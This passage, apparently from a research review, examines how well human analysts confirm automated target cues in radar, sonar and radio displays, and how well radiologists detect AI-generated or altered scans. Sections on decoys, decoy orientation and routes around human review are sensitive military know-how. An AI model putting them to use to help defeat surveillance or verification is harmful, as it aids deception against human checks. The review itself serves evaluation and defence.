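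Eye tracking of nine of the analysts was consistent with this. They spent an average of 3.6 seconds looking at a target with an ellipse and 2.7 seconds at one without. For bulldozers and trucks the times were 3.3 and 2.2 seconds. The analysts never looked at 52 of the vehicles, about 6% of the total, and they skipped cued vehicles as often as uncued ones. Requiring a person to review every cue therefore doesn't ensure that they look at every one. Some analysts also went back to vehicles they had already examined, perhaps because they had lost track of which ones they had checked.

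### A reference picture that follows the cue

In half of the trials, the analysts could open a reference window beside the image. It showed an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, one SAR image of it and some sketches. The hit rate was 79% with or without the window, and the false alarm rate hardly changed.

The design of the window may be part of the reason. If an analyst clicked on a correctly cued target, the window showed that type of vehicle. If the analyst clicked on a falsely cued bulldozer or truck, the window first showed one of the three combat vehicles, chosen at random, so the first picture supported the software's mistake. The analyst could scroll to the bulldozer and the truck, but had to think of doing so.

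Real software could easily behave the same way, since a natural design is to show a reference picture of whatever it has named. False alarms did not rise, so the results don't show that the window misled anyone. They do suggest that a reference picture adds little when it only illustrates the label.

The analysts also spent much of their time in the window on the photograph, which was the hardest part to compare with the radar image. They looked at it for an average of 4.9 seconds, compared with 3.7 for the SAR image and 0.2 for the sketches. The single SAR image showed the vehicle from one direction, while the vehicles in the scenes faced many ways. Several analysts asked for SAR images from different angles, which seems sensible because a vehicle's bright points change so much as it turns.

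Setter and colleagues say that the window also slowed the analysts, from 3.85 to 4.65 seconds per vehicle, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the window caused it is also unclear, because their results table gives the same two averages for the experiment's two magnifying tools, not for the window.

The experiments with photographs gave some reason to expect that showing several candidates would work better than showing one. A 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, described in a review by See and colleagues, found that this depended on the software's error rate. Participants looked for targets among blurred black silhouettes. When the software wrongly marked 10% of the non-targets, participants did best with a ranked list of the three closest matches. When it wrongly marked 40%, the same list gave the worst results of the three kinds of help. Silhouettes are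 much simpler than SAR images, but a list from unreliable software may just give reviewers more ways to agree with it.

When asked what else would help, the analysts in Haifa mentioned a radar image of the same area from another time, an ordinary aerial photograph, the dimensions of the vehicles, and information on how such vehicles are usually deployed. Most of this information comes from outside the image they were judging, so a spoofer who altered only that image would leave the outside information unchanged.

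### How much a confirmation is worth

The rates from Haifa make it possible to calculate how much more a commander should trust a cue after an analyst has accepted it. Suppose that the software places 100 cues and 80 are right. The analyst accepts 84% of the 80 correct ones, which is about 67, and 40% of the 20 false ones, which is 8. Of the 75 accepted cues, 67 are right, or 89%. In general, if r is the share of cues that are right, h the share of correct cues that the reviewer accepts and f the share of false ones,

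P(cue is right, given that the reviewer accepts it) = rh ÷ [rh + (1 − r)f]

Confirmation therefore raises the chance that a cue is right from 80% to 89%. About 13 of the 25 rejected cues mark real targets, so a rejection is wrong about half the time.

Now suppose that spoofing has made the software so much worse that only 20 of the 100 cues are right. If the analyst judges cues as well as before, accepting 84% of the correct ones and 40% of the false ones, 17 correct and 32 false cues get through. A confirmed cue then has a 34% chance of being right.

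A confirmation multiplies the odds that a cue is right by h/f, which is 0.84/0.40, or 2.1. Odds of 4 to 1 become 8.4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 1 to 2. If a second analyst who made independent mistakes also confirmed the cue, the odds would be multiplied by 2.1 again, and the probability in the second case would rise from 34% to 52%. Two people looking at the same picture are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

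The 34% depends on acceptance rates staying fixed when the software gets worse, and there is evidence that they don't. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, varied the share of correct cues in an experiment with 12 expert SAR analysts. The analysts had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when the cues were less reliable. The researchers interpret this as a change in how readily analysts call something a target.

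Suppose a more cautious analyst accepts only 20% of false cues, rather than 40%, but is just as able to tell correct cues from false ones (d′ stays at 1.25, the value given by accepting 84% of correct cues and 40% of false ones). The analyst would then accept 66% of correct cues, and so reject a third of the real targets. The chance that a confirmed cue is right would rise from 34% to 45%.

The table gives the chance that a confirmed cue is right in three cases: this cautious analyst, the rates measured in 2008, and false targets that look just like real ones.

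| Share of cues that are right before review | Measured rates (84% and 40%) | More cautious (66% and 20%) | False targets look real (84% and 84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 93% | 80% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% | 45% | 20% |

In the last column, the review changes nothing. The 40% comes from bulldozers and trucks, which differ from tanks in ways a trained person can often see. A perfect decoy would be accepted as often as a tank, so h/f would be 1. A competent spoofer's results would probably fall between the first and last columns, with more false cues than usual and a higher acceptance rate for each.

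Analysts also need a reason to be cautious. If they find ellipses around one bulldozer after another, they will soon stop trusting the software. If the ellipses surround convincing decoys, the analysts can't see the errors and may keep accepting cues at a rate that was appropriate before the attack. In the 2008 experiment, analysts received no feedback during the trials. In the field, a reviewer may wait days to learn whether a target was real, or may never find out.

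### Lookalikes and spoofed images

*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) tested people with a vehicle that was supposed to resemble the target, which was again a Scud launcher. The lookalike was the M-548, an American tracked cargo carrier that developers of ATR software often used to test whether their programs could tell the two apart. The ten participants, nearly all military aircrew, judged 1,560 simulated SAR images with up to three cargo carriers among 15 to 135 trees.

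Participants detected launchers very well, with a hit rate of 93%, a false alarm rate of 4% and an average d′ of 3.4. When they correctly reported a launcher and had to point to it, they chose a cargo carrier only 0.5% of the time. Adding more carriers did not reduce accuracy, but having two or more slowed people by about a third of a second.

See and colleagues' explanation is that the vehicle was not very confusing. The M-548 is six metres long, less than half the length of the launcher, and a machine gun on its cab produced a distinctive tail in the radar image. Developers of recognition software considered it a good lookalike, but the people reading the images did not. This is encouraging for human review, since a reviewer may easily reject a lookalike that is difficult for a program to distinguish.

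These results are encouraging, but the images were simulated, and the participants saw each of the 312 images five times. They had also studied pictures of both vehicles at every angle used in the test. Even so, they did worse when the launcher pointed directly towards or away from the radar, because its length and the carrier's tail were then harder to see. A spoofer who can choose which way a decoy faces would have a reason to choose one of these two directions.

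People also confuse a lookalike with the real thing more often when fewer visible features set it apart. The same report describes a 1997 study by O'Kane and colleagues, in which 18 tank gunners identified 15 military vehicles in heat-camera images. The researchers counted the features that distinguished each pair of vehicles, such as wheels instead of tracks or the presence of a gun. A quarter of the confusions involved pairs one step apart on their scale, while fewer than 5% involved the most different pairs, nine steps apart. The pattern is probably similar for radar images.

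The three main studies (Matzen et al., See et al. and Setter et al.) did not use spoofed data, and neither did the test with cargo carriers. The false cues in these experiments were ordinary software errors, or imitations of them, on objects that nobody had tried to make look like targets. There seems to be no published experiment in which trained readers had to tell spoofed SAR images from genuine ones. The closest is the work of Zhu and colleagues, in which experts rated jammed scenes but were not asked to detect the jamming.

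Two of the studies came close, by accident, to testing how people read spoofed images. In one, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) used scenes that originally contained corner reflectors, which researchers now propose using to fool classifiers. Before the experiment, the team painted over the reflectors with background pixels and set the cueing procedure to ignore those places. This made sense for a study of vehicle detection, but if they had left some reflectors in, they could have recorded how often people mistook one for part of a launcher and whether a cue made the mistake more common.

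Setter and colleagues made the scenes for the 2008 experiment by inserting vehicles from the MSTAR collection into separate backgrounds, matching the direction of the shadows and arranging the vehicles as an army would. An intruder adding a false tank to a stored image would have to solve much the same problems. The analysts had to identify each vehicle but not judge whether it belonged in the image, so their answers don't show whether they could have spotted the insertion.

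Either design would need only small changes to test spoofing. Researchers could add scatterers to some of the vehicles, as Ye and colleagues did in their computer experiments, and attach the wrong labels that a classifier then produces. They would also need unaltered vehicles with the same wrong labels, to separate the effect of the scatterers from that of the labels. For now, the best evidence on how experts handle deliberately altered images comes from medicine, where researchers have shown tampered scans to radiologists.

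## Experiments with people reading sonar and radio displays

Navies have long trained people to search sonar plots for faint lines and to identify ships and echoes by ear. Experiments since the 1960s show that people can be very good at this, but researchers usually tested whether people could find or name a signal, not whether they could recognise a fake.

### Faint lines in a plot

When a ship's machinery makes only a faint line in a passive sonar plot, no single point on the line stands out from the noise, so the operator has to combine many points by eye. Suppose noise alone darkens 20% of the points in each frequency channel and a faint tone raises this to 35%. After three minutes at one point per second, the channel with the tone should have about 63 dark points and an empty channel about 36. The count in an empty channel varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about five,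 so the tone stands out clearly.

*Effect of Hard Limiting on the Recognition Differential of Gram Type Displays* (Pryor and Kendall, 1973) compared an operator with software at detecting faint tones in noise. A computer simulated 470 channels of noise and, about 30 times an hour, added a tone to one of them for ten minutes. The operator watched the plot come off a paper recorder while software added up the same data. When both made roughly the same number of false detections (about four an hour for the operator), the operator needed faint tones to be about 2 dB stronger than the software did, or 1.6 times as powerful.

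The gap was larger at first. To reduce it, the team narrowed the recorder's stylus, lit the paper with polarised light and added a small mirror that let the operator look along the lines at a shallow angle. The light and mirror improved performance by at least 2 dB, which is as large as the remaining gap. An operator at a badly lit console might therefore do considerably worse than these results suggest.

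People also fail to use all the evidence on a screen. In *Human efficiency for visual detection of targets on cathode ray tube displays*, DiVita and Hanna (1992) showed observers simulated plots that contained a target half the time. The observers were 3 to 5 dB less sensitive than the best possible detector. When the researchers coloured the column to be judged red, the gap narrowed to 2 dB. The red column showed observers where to look but, unlike the cues in the radar experiments, did not suggest that a target was there.

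*The Relative Effectiveness of Four Color Coding Techniques for Intensity Coding* compared four colour schemes on simulated mine-detection displays. One scheme used strong colours and showed signal strength through both brightness and hue. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it gave more hits and better identification than the other three for the two weakest levels of target.

### Echoes and ships by ear

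Active sonar sends out a pulse, and an operator can listen to the echoes. *Collaboratively Identifying and Referring to Sounds with Words and Phrases* (Brock, Gaumond and colleagues, 2014) reviews several studies in which both experts and novices could hear the difference between echoes from targets and clutter, meaning echoes from anything else. In one study, eleven people with no sonar experience rated how alike 19 echoes sounded, without knowing what had caused them. The researchers excluded three listeners whose ratings were unlike the rest, and in the remaining ratings the target echoes formed a distinct group. Afterwards, listeners described the sounds with words such as "ping" and "swoosh".

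People did much better at first with these sounds than students did with radar images of aircraft, perhaps because everyone has heard objects being struck. People can also hear very fine differences between echoes. In a 2006 experiment, Au and Stamper played people echoes from hollow cylinders whose walls differed in thickness by 0.2 to 0.8 millimetres. The listeners distinguished a standard cylinder from the others 97.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a dolphin that had done the same task with its own sonar.

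Brock and colleagues write that human operators tend to be reliably better than software at classifying underwater sounds, and Tucker and Brown (2005) say experienced listeners are better at classifying brief ones. Both comparisons are with software that is now more than a decade old, so the human advantage may have shrunk or disappeared.

Recognising a ship from its own noise is harder. *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals* (Mackie, 1974) summarises seven years of work with US Navy operators, most of them from submarines. The detailed reports were classified, and the summary describes the effects without giving scores. Operators differed greatly in ability, and experience explained only part of the difference. They often confused threatening and harmless classes of ship, because the two can sound alike. Operators with both sound and a visual display did better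 than those with sound alone.

Mackie's team also built a tape player that held recordings from several classes of ship, so operators could compare an unknown sound with each. Experienced operators classified sounds better with it, and the weaker ones improved most. The reference window in the Haifa radar experiment brought no such benefit, possibly because it showed only one vehicle when opened. Comparing sounds with the tape player would still not expose a replayed recording of a real ship.

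The task in another of Mackie's experiments was close to confirming a machine's label. Experienced operators listened to recordings and reported the clues they heard, such as sounds associated with a particular kind of machinery. Before each recording, the researchers suggested what the ship was. Half of the suggestions were true and half were plausible but false, and the operators could not know which. The suggestions changed the clues operators reported, in line with stereotypes about each class of ship.

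A reviewer who sees the label "submarine" before listening may therefore hear evidence for it that isn't there. Asking reviewers to write down what they hear before they see the label would be an easy precaution, but their descriptions may be of limited use to anyone else. In Brock and colleagues' own experiment, pairs of listeners in separate rooms had to put the same echoes in the same order by talking to each other, and they often found each other's descriptions hard to understand at first.

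### Mines in side-scan images

In *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery*, Barngrover (2014) tested people with and without help from software. His 450 images of San Diego Bay contained 150 views of dummy mines. On its own, his classifier found 96% of them with 28 false alarms per square kilometre. At a stricter setting, it found 90% with 11 false alarms per square kilometre.

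Barngrover then showed pieces of the images to volunteers at five pieces a second, while a headset recorded their brain activity and software looked for signs of interest. Six volunteers did poorly when they saw large pieces that the classifier had not screened. A mine could be anywhere in a piece, and they had a fifth of a second to find it. In the other tests, volunteers saw small pieces centred on the classifier's detections. The classifier's stricter settings produced few detections, so he added many pieces with nothing like a mine in them to keep mines rare. None of the thirteen volunteers tested at the loosest setting improved on the classifier's overall accuracy, but two of the five tested at the strictest setting improved on it substantially.

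These figures reflect the speed of the test as much as human ability, and Barngrover writes that human operators still outperformed software at finding mines. Reviewing only what a machine has found also limits what people can find. At the strictest setting, the classifier had already missed about a tenth of the mines, so even a perfect viewer could not have found more than about 90%.

Operators with more time can compare a new image with an older one of the same place. In *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline*, Barrett (2008) gave 31 people ten pairs of side-scan images and asked them to circle two new objects in each pair. The participants were mostly students at a US Navy graduate school and members of the public. They found 87% of the largest objects, 30% of the medium-sized ones and 37% of the smallest. They did slightly better with the images side by side (61%) than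 with one printed on a transparent sheet and laid over the other (53%). Barrett did not record wrongly circled objects, so his results give no false alarm rate or d′.

Barrett made the images in Microsoft Paint. He erased objects by copying patches of sand over them and pasted in others from different sonar images. All the pictures the participants saw were therefore doctored, but he asked them only what had been added. The experiment did not test whether people notice that an object has been covered with sand, as an intruder would do to hide a mine.

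Other researchers have studied how best to divide the images between people and software. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tried several divisions on data from a real mine search and found that they could improve recognition. Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, decided which images went to experts and which to the computer using a map of how difficult each part of the seabed was. This uses people's time sensibly when errors are accidental, but an adversary who learned the rule could place a decoy on the kind of seabed that only the software examines.

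### Radio displays

Pryor and Kendall simulated a generic spectrum analyser, so their results are also a reasonable guide to how well people can find a steady, narrow signal in a radio waterfall. The results are less reliable for short bursts, which averaging weakens. If each line of the waterfall averages one second of data, a 10-millisecond burst contributes only a hundredth of its power to the line, a loss of 20 dB. Practice at spotting lines will not help people see a burst that the averaging has buried in noise.

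Naming a signal is a different skill, which the sonar experiments did not test. An eight-phase signal should appear in a constellation plot as a ring of eight clusters of dots. When the signal has 100 times the power of the noise (20 dB), the clusters are clearly separate, because the halfway point between neighbours is more than five standard deviations from the centre of each. When the signal has only 10 times the power of the noise (10 dB), that distance falls to 1.7 standard deviations and the clusters begin to merge, though a four-phase signal would still show four fairly distinct clusters. A trained person's accuracy should therefore depend heavily on the noise level and on which modulations are possible. A useful study would report hit and false alarm rates for each modulation at several noise levels, and record which modulations people confuse.

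### What each display keeps

The table compares what a trained person can pick up from each display with what the software usually removes.

| Display | What a person can see or hear | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar plot | Steady tones, their spacing and slow changes | Phase and very brief sounds |
| Headphones | Rhythm, tone quality and changes in pitch | Sounds from other directions |
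| Side-scan image | Size, bright edges and shadows | Phase and the pitch of the echo |
| Radio spectrogram | Frequency, bandwidth and timing | Phase and very brief bursts |
| Constellation plot | Number and arrangement of signal states | When each state occurred |

Doll and Hanna (1989) found in *Enhanced detection with bimodal sonar displays* that uncertainty about the signal harmed detection by eye more than by ear. Headphones may therefore be especially useful when an operator doesn't know what to expect.

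Processing can also make a property easier to hear. An echo from an approaching submarine has a slightly higher pitch than the pulse, an effect called Doppler shift. If the submarine approaches at five metres a second, a 5,000-hertz pulse comes back about 33 hertz higher, a change of 0.7%. If the receiver moves the whole band down so that an unshifted echo plays at 800 hertz, the same 33 hertz is a 4% change, most of a semitone. Harabedian and Mackie, in *Studies of Doppler Recognition Using the SQS-23 Sonar*, examined how playback frequency affects operators' ability to hear such shifts, and whether operators can recognise when there is none. Hearing the shift helps an operator tell a moving submarine from a rock, but a device that returned the pulse at a slightly higher frequency would produce the same pitch.

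Small design choices can remove evidence too. Pryor and Kendall also tested a plot that could print only black or white. To detect a signal, operators needed it to be just 1 dB stronger than with shades of grey, but they could no longer judge its strength once it darkened nearly every point. A false signal far too loud for the ship it imitates would therefore look the same as a believable one.

### Detecting a signal and authenticating it

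An operator who becomes better at finding signals will also report more imitations. Suppose two operators each wrongly report 5% of empty channels. One has a d′ of 1.5 for faint tones and reports 44% of them, while the other has a d′ of 3 and reports 91%. If an adversary plays a recording that puts exactly the same line on the plot as a real faint tone, each operator will report the imitations at the same rate as the real tones. As with the perfect decoy tanks, both operators have a d′ of zero for telling the imitation from the real tone.

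Au and Stamper's results suggest that a skilled listener who knows the real object's echo well could recognize an imperfect imitation, such as a hollow decoy with walls of the wrong thickness. At sea, the listener may not know the real echo, and distance, noise and the object's angle would all change how it sounds.

Software that generates sounds may remove even that advantage. Brock and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners sorted synthetic impact sounds into glass, metal and wood, and agreed well enough for the researchers to work out which acoustic properties made a sound seem metallic. Brock and colleagues hope to find the properties that listeners rely on in sonar and copy them until people classify artificial echoes like real ones. They want to improve classifiers, but if they succeed, listeners would also be unable to tell the two apart.

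*Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* describes experiments in which researchers added artificial signals to sonar displays and told operators how they had done, to keep them alert during long watches. Operators found targets sooner and spent more time looking at the screen, but false alarms rose modestly. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators. The researchers measured detection, which improved partly because operators became more willing to report a target. That is useful on a quiet watch, but it would also make them more willing to report a false target.

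Operators may fall back on whether a contact sounds typical of its class. In Mackie's experiment with true and false suggestions, operators' judgements of how typical a sound was did not depend on whether the suggested class was correct. So even in genuine recordings, sounding like a typical submarine did not make a ship more likely to be one.

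## Experiments with experts shown altered medical scans

Since 2019, researchers have tested several times whether radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, can tell false images from genuine ones. The radar and sonar experiments did not include this test.

A CT (computed tomography) scan is a useful comparison because software computes it, like a SAR image, from measurements that nobody can read directly. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and records how much gets through. If half get through along one line, the reading is the same whether a small dense lump or a long stretch of slightly dense tissue absorbed the rest. Software combines the readings from all directions to work out μ, how strongly each small block of the body absorbs X-rays, and stores it relative to water:

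CT value = 1,000 · (μ − μ_water) ÷ μ_water

Water is 0 on this scale and air is about −1,000. The screen can't show the whole range clearly, so a radiologist examining the lungs displays only values near those of lung tissue, and bone turns plain white.

Reading a medical scan takes years of training, and specialists still disagree about genuine ones. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* that four radiologists agreed on only 928 of 2,669 suspected findings in one large collection. A plain X-ray is less like radar than these scans are, because its detector records the picture more or less directly.

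In all these experiments, the false content was in the finished image. The closest military case is an intruder who alters or replaces a stored SAR image before it reaches the classifier and the reviewer.

### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience to look for lung cancer in 80 CT scans. Software had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half with cancer and half without. The radiologists did not know that any scans were altered, and spent about ten minutes on each scan.

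The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancers, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with cancers removed. They were right in 59 of 60 readings of genuine scans. Mirsky and colleagues give average success rates of 99.2% for additions and 95.8% for removals. The rate for removals is higher than 81 out of 90 probably because many patients had several cancers, and a radiologist who found a trace of just one still counted the patient as ill.

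One of the three experts noticed some noise around a removed cancer, but they reported nothing else abnormal about the scans. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The team also tested screening software that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added cancers and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with cancers removed. A radiologist checking the software's work would therefore have confirmed about 99% of the added cancers.

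In a second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the alterations in 20 new scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for additions but only to 90% for removals. (The paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%.) The radiologists' accuracy was 61% in detecting additions and 39% for removals.

According to the paper's table of individual judgements, the experts recognised only 2 of 30 removals, so the 39% is not the share of removals they found. They also wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 places where there had never been a cancer. These numbers are too small to show that the experts did worse than guessing, but there is no sign that they could detect removals at all. Barrett's sonar experiment, in which objects were covered with sand, left open whether people notice that something is missing. This trial suggests that they may not, even when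 they are looking for removals.

The radiologists could detect cruder fakes. One of them examined 20 more scans, half of them with a real cancer pasted in from another patient, and identified all ten fakes. The pasted cancers had mismatched noise and cut across airways. But the radiologist called three of the ten genuine scans fake.

### Newer generated images

More recent studies use images from newer software, and most tell the radiologists that some are fake. Of these, a 2025 experiment by Tordjman and colleagues had the most radiologists, 17 from six countries. Its abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Without knowing the study's purpose, the radiologists first assessed 154 X-rays, half of them generated by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed without prompting that the set contained generated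 images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a medical commentary, wrongly reports this as 41% of the images.

After the warning, the participants correctly classified 75% of the X-rays in the first set and 70% in a second set, made by RoentGen, a program that generates chest X-rays. *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) also used RoentGen images, and its 16 warned radiologists averaged 80.1% accuracy. In a similar experiment reported in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74% of generated X-rays and 86% of genuine ones.

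In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists on images from newer OpenAI and Google models. The radiologists caught 56% of the X-rays generated from a written description alone, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray of a healthy person. Starting from a real X-ray keeps much of its anatomy and texture, so the models have less to get wrong.

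False details in otherwise real scans are also hard to detect. In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed 13 radiologists 45 real tumours and 45 that software had added to CT scans. Although the researchers showed them where every tumour was, the radiologists identified only 51% of the false ones overall and 31% of the false ones in the pancreas.

Kannan and colleagues tested one radiologist on 100 lung nodules, half of them generated. The radiologist was right 66% of the time with closely cropped pictures and 56% with the whole scan, so seeing the surroundings, which might have exposed a badly placed nodule, didn't help.

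The table compares the studies using d′, which is zero when someone is guessing. I calculated d′ from the published rates, and worked out some of the false alarm rates from the overall accuracy.

| Study | What was false | False images caught | Genuine images called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eyes Tell the Truth* | Whole X-ray | 74% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole X-ray, from text | 56% | 8% | 1.6 |
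| Tordjman and colleagues | Whole X-ray, from GPT-4o | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | X-ray based on a real one | 34% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Nodule, cropped | 60% | 28% | 0.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Tumour in a real scan | 51% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Nodule, whole scan | 56% | 44% | 0.3 |

Radiologists were generally better at spotting images that were entirely false than real images that software had partly changed. This is a problem for reviewers of stored radar images, because an intruder would probably add a tank to a real scene rather than generate a new one. In one exception to the pattern, *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists declined about 42% of the time to say which X-ray was generated, and were right only 50.4% of the time when they did choose.

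### What a warning changes

A warning gives experts a reason to suspect an image, but it may not make them better at telling which images are false. In the table, Tordjman's radiologists caught about 80% of the false X-rays and Wang's caught 45% overall, yet d′ was about 1.4 in the first study and 1.3 in the second. The studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap in detection rates seems to come from how willing the radiologists were to call an image false.

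When false images are rare, this willingness leads radiologists to flag far more genuine images than false ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 X-rays are false. At the rates in Tordjman's study, radiologists would catch eight of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 genuine ones. At the rates in Wang's, they would catch four or five and wrongly flag about 760. A hospital could not keep investigating that many X-rays for long, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest that radiologists who expect to be wrong may not report their suspicions.

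*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that asking experts whether scans are real can make them doubt genuine ones. The researchers showed five specialists 100 genuine mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and asked whether each was real, without telling them that all of them were. Two specialists accepted about 90% as real, but the other three accepted only 60%, 60% and 53%.

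The specialists then judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered to add or remove signs of cancer. Next, they studied 100 altered images beside the originals, with a third picture showing the difference, and judged a new set of 440. The table gives their results before and after this training.

| Specialist's experience | Altered images caught, before → after | Genuine images accepted, before → after |
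|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

After the training, the specialist with 13 years of experience caught more altered images but also rejected more genuine ones. If every genuine image not accepted counts as a false alarm, d′ (a measure of how well someone tells altered images from genuine ones) fell from 0.41 to 0.36, so the training made this person more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. The specialist with 12 years of experience improved the most, and their overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, but part of that gain also came from being more willing to call images false.

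The effect of a warning on radiologists' ability to detect false images is harder to measure, because radiologists who haven't been warned don't say which images they think are false. One who sees an oddly smooth bone may blame the X-ray machine and say nothing. A warning can help this person use evidence that was already visible. It could do little for the radiologists looking for removed cancers, who apparently had no visible evidence to use.

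### Experience, comparison images and second opinions

Knowing how disease looks does not necessarily teach radiologists how generated images go wrong, and experience made only a limited difference in these experiments. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that published Tordjman's study, reports no correlation between accuracy and years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. But Wu and colleagues found that junior radiologists caught 41.5% of false tumours, below the group's average of 51.1%. In *CAFusion* (2025), a radiologist with five years of experience correctly judged 57.7% of real and generated lymph nodes, and one with more than ten years judged 61.0% correctly.

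Showing radiologists a genuine image for comparison helped more. Wang and colleagues took the false X-rays that each radiologist had missed, showed each beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was false. The radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this is roughly the score they would get by recognising 63% of the false images and guessing on the rest. They knew that exactly one image in each pair was false, which a reviewer in a hospital or a command post would not know.

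Second opinions may help too. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, the radiologists' accuracy rose to 96.7% when they voted, so many of their mistakes must have been on different images. The gain might be smaller with better fakes. When Wang's radiologists judged the X-rays based on real ones, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, which suggests that few of these images had flaws everyone could see.

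In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, radiologists took only slightly longer to diagnose generated X-rays than genuine ones (27.4 seconds versus 25.6), and they spent about nine seconds on either kind when judging authenticity. Hesitation was therefore a weak sign that an image was fake. In the radar experiment by See and colleagues, by contrast, people took longer when the software's cues were all false. The radiologists' pupils were smaller when they looked at generated images, even before the warning. They may have recognized the fakes unconsciously, but pupils also shrink when a picture is brighter.

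### Whether AI models do better

AI models did not consistently beat the radiologists. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that on the images from GPT-4o, the radiologists' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 85.1% for GPT-4o itself, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so part of its advantage may have come from judging images it had generated.

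In the study by Wong and colleagues, all six models scored below the radiologists' 80.1%. The best, GPT 5.2 Thinking, reached 71.7%, and DeepSeek 3.2 scored 50%, no better than guessing. These are general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Software trained for the task is a more promising approach. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 90,000 genuine and altered medical images and trained a detector to mark the suspicious area before classifying the image. It was 7.65% more accurate than strong existing detectors. They also tested it on alterations made by programs whose output was not in the training data, which matters because an adversary is unlikely to supply examples.

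### Radiologists and military reviewers

Radiologists have some advantages over people who read radar images. They know how a body is arranged, and disease usually affects the tissue around it. The guidelines that doctors wrote for Chen and colleagues include checking whether a tumour has caused the expected swelling or pressure. A radar reader can similarly check whether a shadow fits the height of a tank, but a landscape has no fixed layout, and a tank could plausibly be in many places.

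Hospitals also have patients' histories and earlier scans, and Zhou and colleagues expect that these would quickly reveal an image of the wrong person. Radiologists in the experiments mostly did not have this information, so they might do better at work than these results suggest. A military reviewer may have an earlier radar image of the same ground, but vehicles move, so a new tank is less suspicious than an unexplained change in a patient's skeleton.

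Military reviewers have the advantage of expecting deception. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* argues that medical expertise depends on a setting where images are normally authentic and nobody is trying to deceive the doctor. The warned radiologists are therefore a better guide to how military reviewers would perform than the unaware ones. But the warnings in these experiments came just before a set of images, and often half or more of the set was false. A reviewer who has seen only genuine images for months may be much less alert, even if trained to expect deception. The analysts in Haifa also knew that some radar cues were false, and still accepted many of them.

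A military reviewer may also be able to check a different sensor, such as a heat camera. The medical equivalent would be a new scan on another machine, and none of these experiments included one.

These experiments also used software to make the false images, rather than altering the patient. The software left traces, such as the overly smooth bones and uniform grain that Tordjman's radiologists noticed. A metal decoy in a field leaves no such traces, so learning to recognise edited images would not help a reviewer to spot one.

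## Records from deployed systems and real incidents

In the experiments with scans and radar images, researchers chose what each viewer saw and knew which images were false, but in a working system the designers choose the display and no one on the reviewer's side knows in advance which data are false. Most published evidence on working systems comes from engineering papers, advisory boards and accident investigations, which cover faults far better than spoofing.

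### What reviewers are shown

In the 1990s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped build the SAIP system for the Pentagon's research agency. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) explain in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* that a new drone, Global Hawk, would collect enough radar imagery in a day to cover 140,000 square kilometres. Seven analysts and a supervisor normally took about half an hour to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes of receiving the data.

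The software first looked for spots that stood out from their surroundings and cut a chip around each. It measured features such as length and width, and checked whether the object was new and whether it belonged to a group of vehicles. It then sharpened the most promising chips and compared them with stored templates. Each template was an average image of one vehicle type from one direction, and each type had 72 templates, one for every five degrees. The software computed the average squared difference between the chip and each template, and converted the smallest difference for each type into a confidence value.

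The analyst saw the label, the confidence value, the sharpened chip and the best-matching templates, and could send the radar back for an image at 30-centimetre resolution. This display was better than the reference window in the Haifa experiment because the templates covered every direction. But the software chose the templates by how well they matched, so the analyst always saw the evidence most favourable to the label.

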